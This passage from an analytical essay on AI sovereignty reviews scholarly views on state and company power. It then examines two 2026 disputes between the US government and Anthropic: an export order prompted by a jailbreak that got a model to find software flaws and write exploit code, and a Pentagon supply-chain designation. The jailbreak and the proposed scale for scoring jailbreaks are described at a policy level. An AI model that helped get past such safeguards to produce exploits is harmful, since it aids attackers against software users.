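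Their output legitimacy is less clear. AI products have improved education and healthcare, but companies have also failed to prevent discrimination and the loss of privacy. Roberts does not think popularity establishes output legitimacy, because a company can sell its product at a loss until its competitors are gone and then change the terms. He concludes that these companies are only "quasi-sovereigns" over AI.

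This adds something the essay lacks. Srivastava and Bullock can describe Blackwater-like arrangements in AI, but their two readings of sovereignty provide no test for whether such arrangements are acceptable. That is a little surprising, since Srivastava's 2023 article questioned whether the large technology companies had any legitimate basis for their authority.

Roberts also disagrees with Srivastava and Bullock about whether a company could ever be sovereign. In a sovereignty cartel, it could not be. But Roberts regards states as first among equals in the digital world, so a company that won real public consent could presumably share sovereignty over a technology. His standard may be too generous to some states. He allows that authoritarian governments could base their legitimacy on results, though he admits that results are hard to measure and easy to manipulate. If good results can make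 up for the lack of a vote in China, it is not obvious why they could never do so for a company.

### Warlords and techno-blocs

Weymouth sees companies as more independent of states. He argues that the authority of the leading AI firms "lies outside state control", drawing on Srivastava's book and her 2023 article but not on the essay with Bullock. He calls these firms "digital warlords" because they control resources that states need and flourish where public institutions are weak. Nvidia supplies 92 per cent of the graphics processors in data centres, and TSMC has about 65 per cent of the market for contract chip manufacturing. Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, has become the standard for AI development, so developers around the world follow technical rules that a private company wrote.

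In this account, states respond by forming *techno-blocs*, selective alliances with firms and other governments that share some AI resources and keep outsiders away from them. The United Arab Emirates joined the American bloc in 2025. It agreed to adopt American security standards and offered money and cheap energy for data centres. In return, it gained access to Nvidia's leading chips, which export controls had previously limited.

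Srivastava and Bullock think public and private power have been entangled from the start. Weymouth thinks companies acquired their power first, and that states are now trying to contain it or use it for themselves. Weymouth's account better explains why governments seem to be in such a hurry. Bradford (2026) describes a similar tension between technology companies, which pursue their own profits, and governments, which depend on those companies for growth and geopolitical influence.

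But Weymouth's evidence does not show that the authority of these firms lies outside the control of *every* state. The American government decided which countries could buy Nvidia's chips, then used access to them to bargain with the Emirates. A company whose best customers need Washington's permission to buy its products is largely under American control. That control has limits, however. In 2026, Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models.

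A government that neither hosts a leading AI company nor controls a resource such a company needs is in a much weaker position. It can pass laws that apply to Nvidia or OpenAI, but it has little to offer or withhold if they prefer to stay away. Weymouth expects techno-blocs to create a hierarchy in which a few states and firms control the most advanced AI and other countries have more limited sovereignty. Srivastava and Bullock leave inequality between rich and poor countries to future research, but it affects their central claim, because states can control AI companies and govern through them only if they have some bargaining power. The United States and China have a great deal, the EU has some because companies want access to its market, and many smaller countries have almost none.

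## What does the argument imply for governing advanced AI?

Srivastava and Bullock do not propose a law, a treaty or an institution. They wrote for scholars of international relations, and they end with questions for those scholars to study:

- How do states and companies cooperate and compete as they gain power from AI, and do regulators make room for private actors?
- What do companies govern on their own, for example by setting standards, and do American and Chinese firms differ in their strategies?
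- How do the United Nations, other intergovernmental bodies and civil society groups respond to AI advances in the private sector?
- Does AI widen or narrow the inequality between the global North and South?
- Under what conditions do states regulate AI in ways that protect rights?
- Will national rules converge or fragment?
- What changes if AI agents gain power over decisions, and could they shift the balance between states and companies?

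The essay gives no explicit policy advice, but one implication is that a regulator may come to depend on the firm it regulates. A ministry that runs its services on a company's model, or learns about the model's dangers mainly from the company, has reason to hesitate before banning the product. The ministry would need some expertise of its own, and probably a second supplier, before a dispute begins.

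The argument also seems to imply that agreements among states alone leave out the companies that run the most capable AI systems and would have to carry the agreements out. Bremmer and Suleyman wanted companies to sign agreements on AI partly for this reason. But if states are as unwilling to admit companies as equals as Srivastava and Bullock think, they are more likely to consult companies than to give them a vote.

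Finally, rules on spending and market share will miss influence over beliefs. A regulator could record every payment to a lobbyist and break up every monopoly without learning whether a popular chatbot had changed its users' opinions.

Two disputes between the US government and Anthropic in 2026 allow a first test of these inferences. Both disputes involve the same company and administration, so they are weak evidence about other countries.

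### The export order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

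The government did not publish the order or explain it in public. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites an American official who confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic's own *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account of the reasons. Researchers at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

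Anthropic complied but objected to both the reasoning and the procedure. It argued that the technique was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. It tested eight other models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and all of them could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the order kept foreigners from an ability they could already get from a Chinese model. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. On procedure, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases.

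The likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The Act allows the Commerce Department to tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but an order against every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

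Without a public explanation, people outside the government had to guess at the motive. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) collected some of their reactions. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the Trump administration, could not tell whether officials were targeting Anthropic or were just extreme about national security. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus blamed the company, which had argued that an earlier Mythos model was too dangerous to release broadly. He wrote that a government eventually "takes you at your word" if you keep describing your product as a munition.

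On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. It stopped the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

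Anthropic also promised the government early access to powerful new models, quick warning of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). "Alignment" is a term from AI safety research, but Lutnick used it to mean agreement with the interests of one state.

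### What the order shows about control

The order is strong evidence that the government can control a company. With one letter, it took a product away from what Anthropic said were hundreds of millions of people. A company with state-like power in its own domain, as Bremmer and Suleyman describe it, would not have had to comply within hours.

The settlement then gave the government more control through the company, since the government's evaluators would work with Anthropic's staff and computing power. This is close to what Srivastava and Bullock predicted. The episode also partly supports the worry about dependence, because the government learned of the jailbreak from a report by Amazon, a partner of Anthropic, and Anthropic built the remedy. But the Commerce Department's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined both the old and the new safeguards.

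Banning the model took little technical knowledge, but deciding when it was safe to bring it back took more than two weeks and a great deal of help from companies. Dependence on companies may therefore do much more to weaken a government's ability to regulate precisely than its ability to impose bans. Such a government will probably use bans too often, because it can impose them without help.

Companies are also drafting the standard that officials might use next time. Together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic proposed to score each jailbreak on four points:

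- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little work it takes to turn it into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone else could obtain the technique.

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on capability gain, because weaker models could do the same things. If this scale had been in force in June, the government would have found the order harder to justify. That might have been a better outcome, but a regulated company would have helped write the test that restrained its regulator. This is the private standard-setting that Srivastava and Bullock wanted scholars to study. Anthropic did add that the eventual rules should be law and apply equally to all leading developers.

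The case supports the inference about agreements among states less strongly. Officials meant to cut off foreigners but cut off Americans too, because of a practical detail in how Anthropic ran its service. Diplomats drafting a treaty on access to AI could easily make the same mistake if they had no engineers to advise them. But the companies would not have to sign the treaty, since their home governments could evidently make them obey it.

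### When one state's control costs another its sovereignty

Srivastava and Bullock discuss American export controls as a weapon against a rival, China. But the June order also hit allies, which shows that one state's control over its firms can reduce the sovereignty of other states, even while all of them use the same AI to govern. The essay underplays this effect.

The immediate damage in June was probably small. The models were three days old, so few governments could have built anything important on them, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. But the order showed that Washington was willing to act without warning.

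In response, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe*, he proposed that EU countries work out together how Anthropic could establish itself in the bloc. He offered the company legal certainty, market access, capital and compatible values, and conceded that people would doubt it could be done.

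A European office would not have helped Anthropic in June, because the order bound an American company and covered foreign nationals wherever they lived. Anthropic would have to move its models and much of its staff out of American jurisdiction to escape such orders. Moving the models would itself be an export, which the US government could try to forbid.

Pröll's idea makes more sense as a way to gain bargaining power. If Anthropic had important data centres and researchers in Europe, an order that cut Europeans off would hurt the company more, and the EU would have something to offer or withhold in return. Europe would still depend on Anthropic, but less one-sidedly.

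### The Pentagon and the supply-chain label

The other dispute was about who decides how the military may use AI. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its models.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a detailed history of what followed. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control. He also thought AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

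On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept or be designated a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide its services, on the ground that they were essential to national security. It is hard to see how a supplier could be both a sabotage risk and essential to national security.

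Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company the same day, and made the formal designation on 3 March.

The Pentagon's argument was partly about reliability. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the military would have to operate a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He feared that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during an operation. By his account, the company had also suggested that the military could call it in real time to ask for an exception to its limits. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the government in court, accepted in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.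 But he argued that a vendor creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical product.

Anthropic replied that it had never tried to approve operations. Amodei agreed that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions. He presented the two limits as a judgement about what the technology could safely do, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The limits were only contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

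### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic's challenge went to two courts. On 27 August the California court ruled for the company on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. It also found that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk.

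The government's own conduct counted heavily against it. Its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael told Amodei in their contract talks that "we are very close here". In April, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news reports indicated that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

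A federal appeals court in Washington took a different view under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion while it heard the case. The judges thought one company's financial losses mattered less than the danger of courts managing military technology during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude posed a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the majority considered balancing the risks of a new technology to be part of the Secretary's job.

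The technical evidence partly supports both sides. Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model that already runs on the Pentagon's systems, as the California court found. But the company trains each replacement model, and a customer cannot fully inspect it. The Pentagon tests new models before approving them, so the remaining risk depends on how much those tests miss.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November. Morse thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

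### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon could punish Anthropic but did not get Claude without the two limits, as it had asked. It also could not stop using Claude at once, and gave itself six months to remove it. Foreign users of Fable 5 had only a few hours. A state that hosts an AI company can decide how quickly to end its own dependence, while other states may have no say in when theirs ends.

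The dispute also bears on influence over beliefs. Michael listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown, so officials evidently cared about the company's power to shape public opinion. Rules on lobbying expenses or market share would not have covered that power. But the California ruling makes it hard for an American government to act on this concern, because the government cannot punish a company for criticising it. Requiring companies to disclose how they train models to handle political questions might be a safer way to oversee such influence, though companies could challenge that in court too.

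Hegseth objected that "unelected tech executives" should not decide how the armed forces fight. The objection is serious, and it would apply equally to a company with much less sensible limits than Anthropic's. But the limit on surveillance protected Americans from their own government, so leaving the matter to the Pentagon is not satisfactory either. Congress could write limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law, so that the protection would not depend on a contract that a company might give up for money or under pressure. A law could also set out when officials may block a model and what reasons they must give, as Anthropic asked in June.

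An American law would do less for other countries, whose citizens cannot vote for Congress. Their governments could ask for an arrangement like the Pentagon's, in which a copy of the model runs on systems the supplier cannot reach. They could also keep a second supplier from another jurisdiction, because two American suppliers could fall under the same order. Neither precaution would fully protect them. The US government could forbid the supplier to hand over a copy, and a copy without updates soon becomes outdated. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with newer versions within five months.
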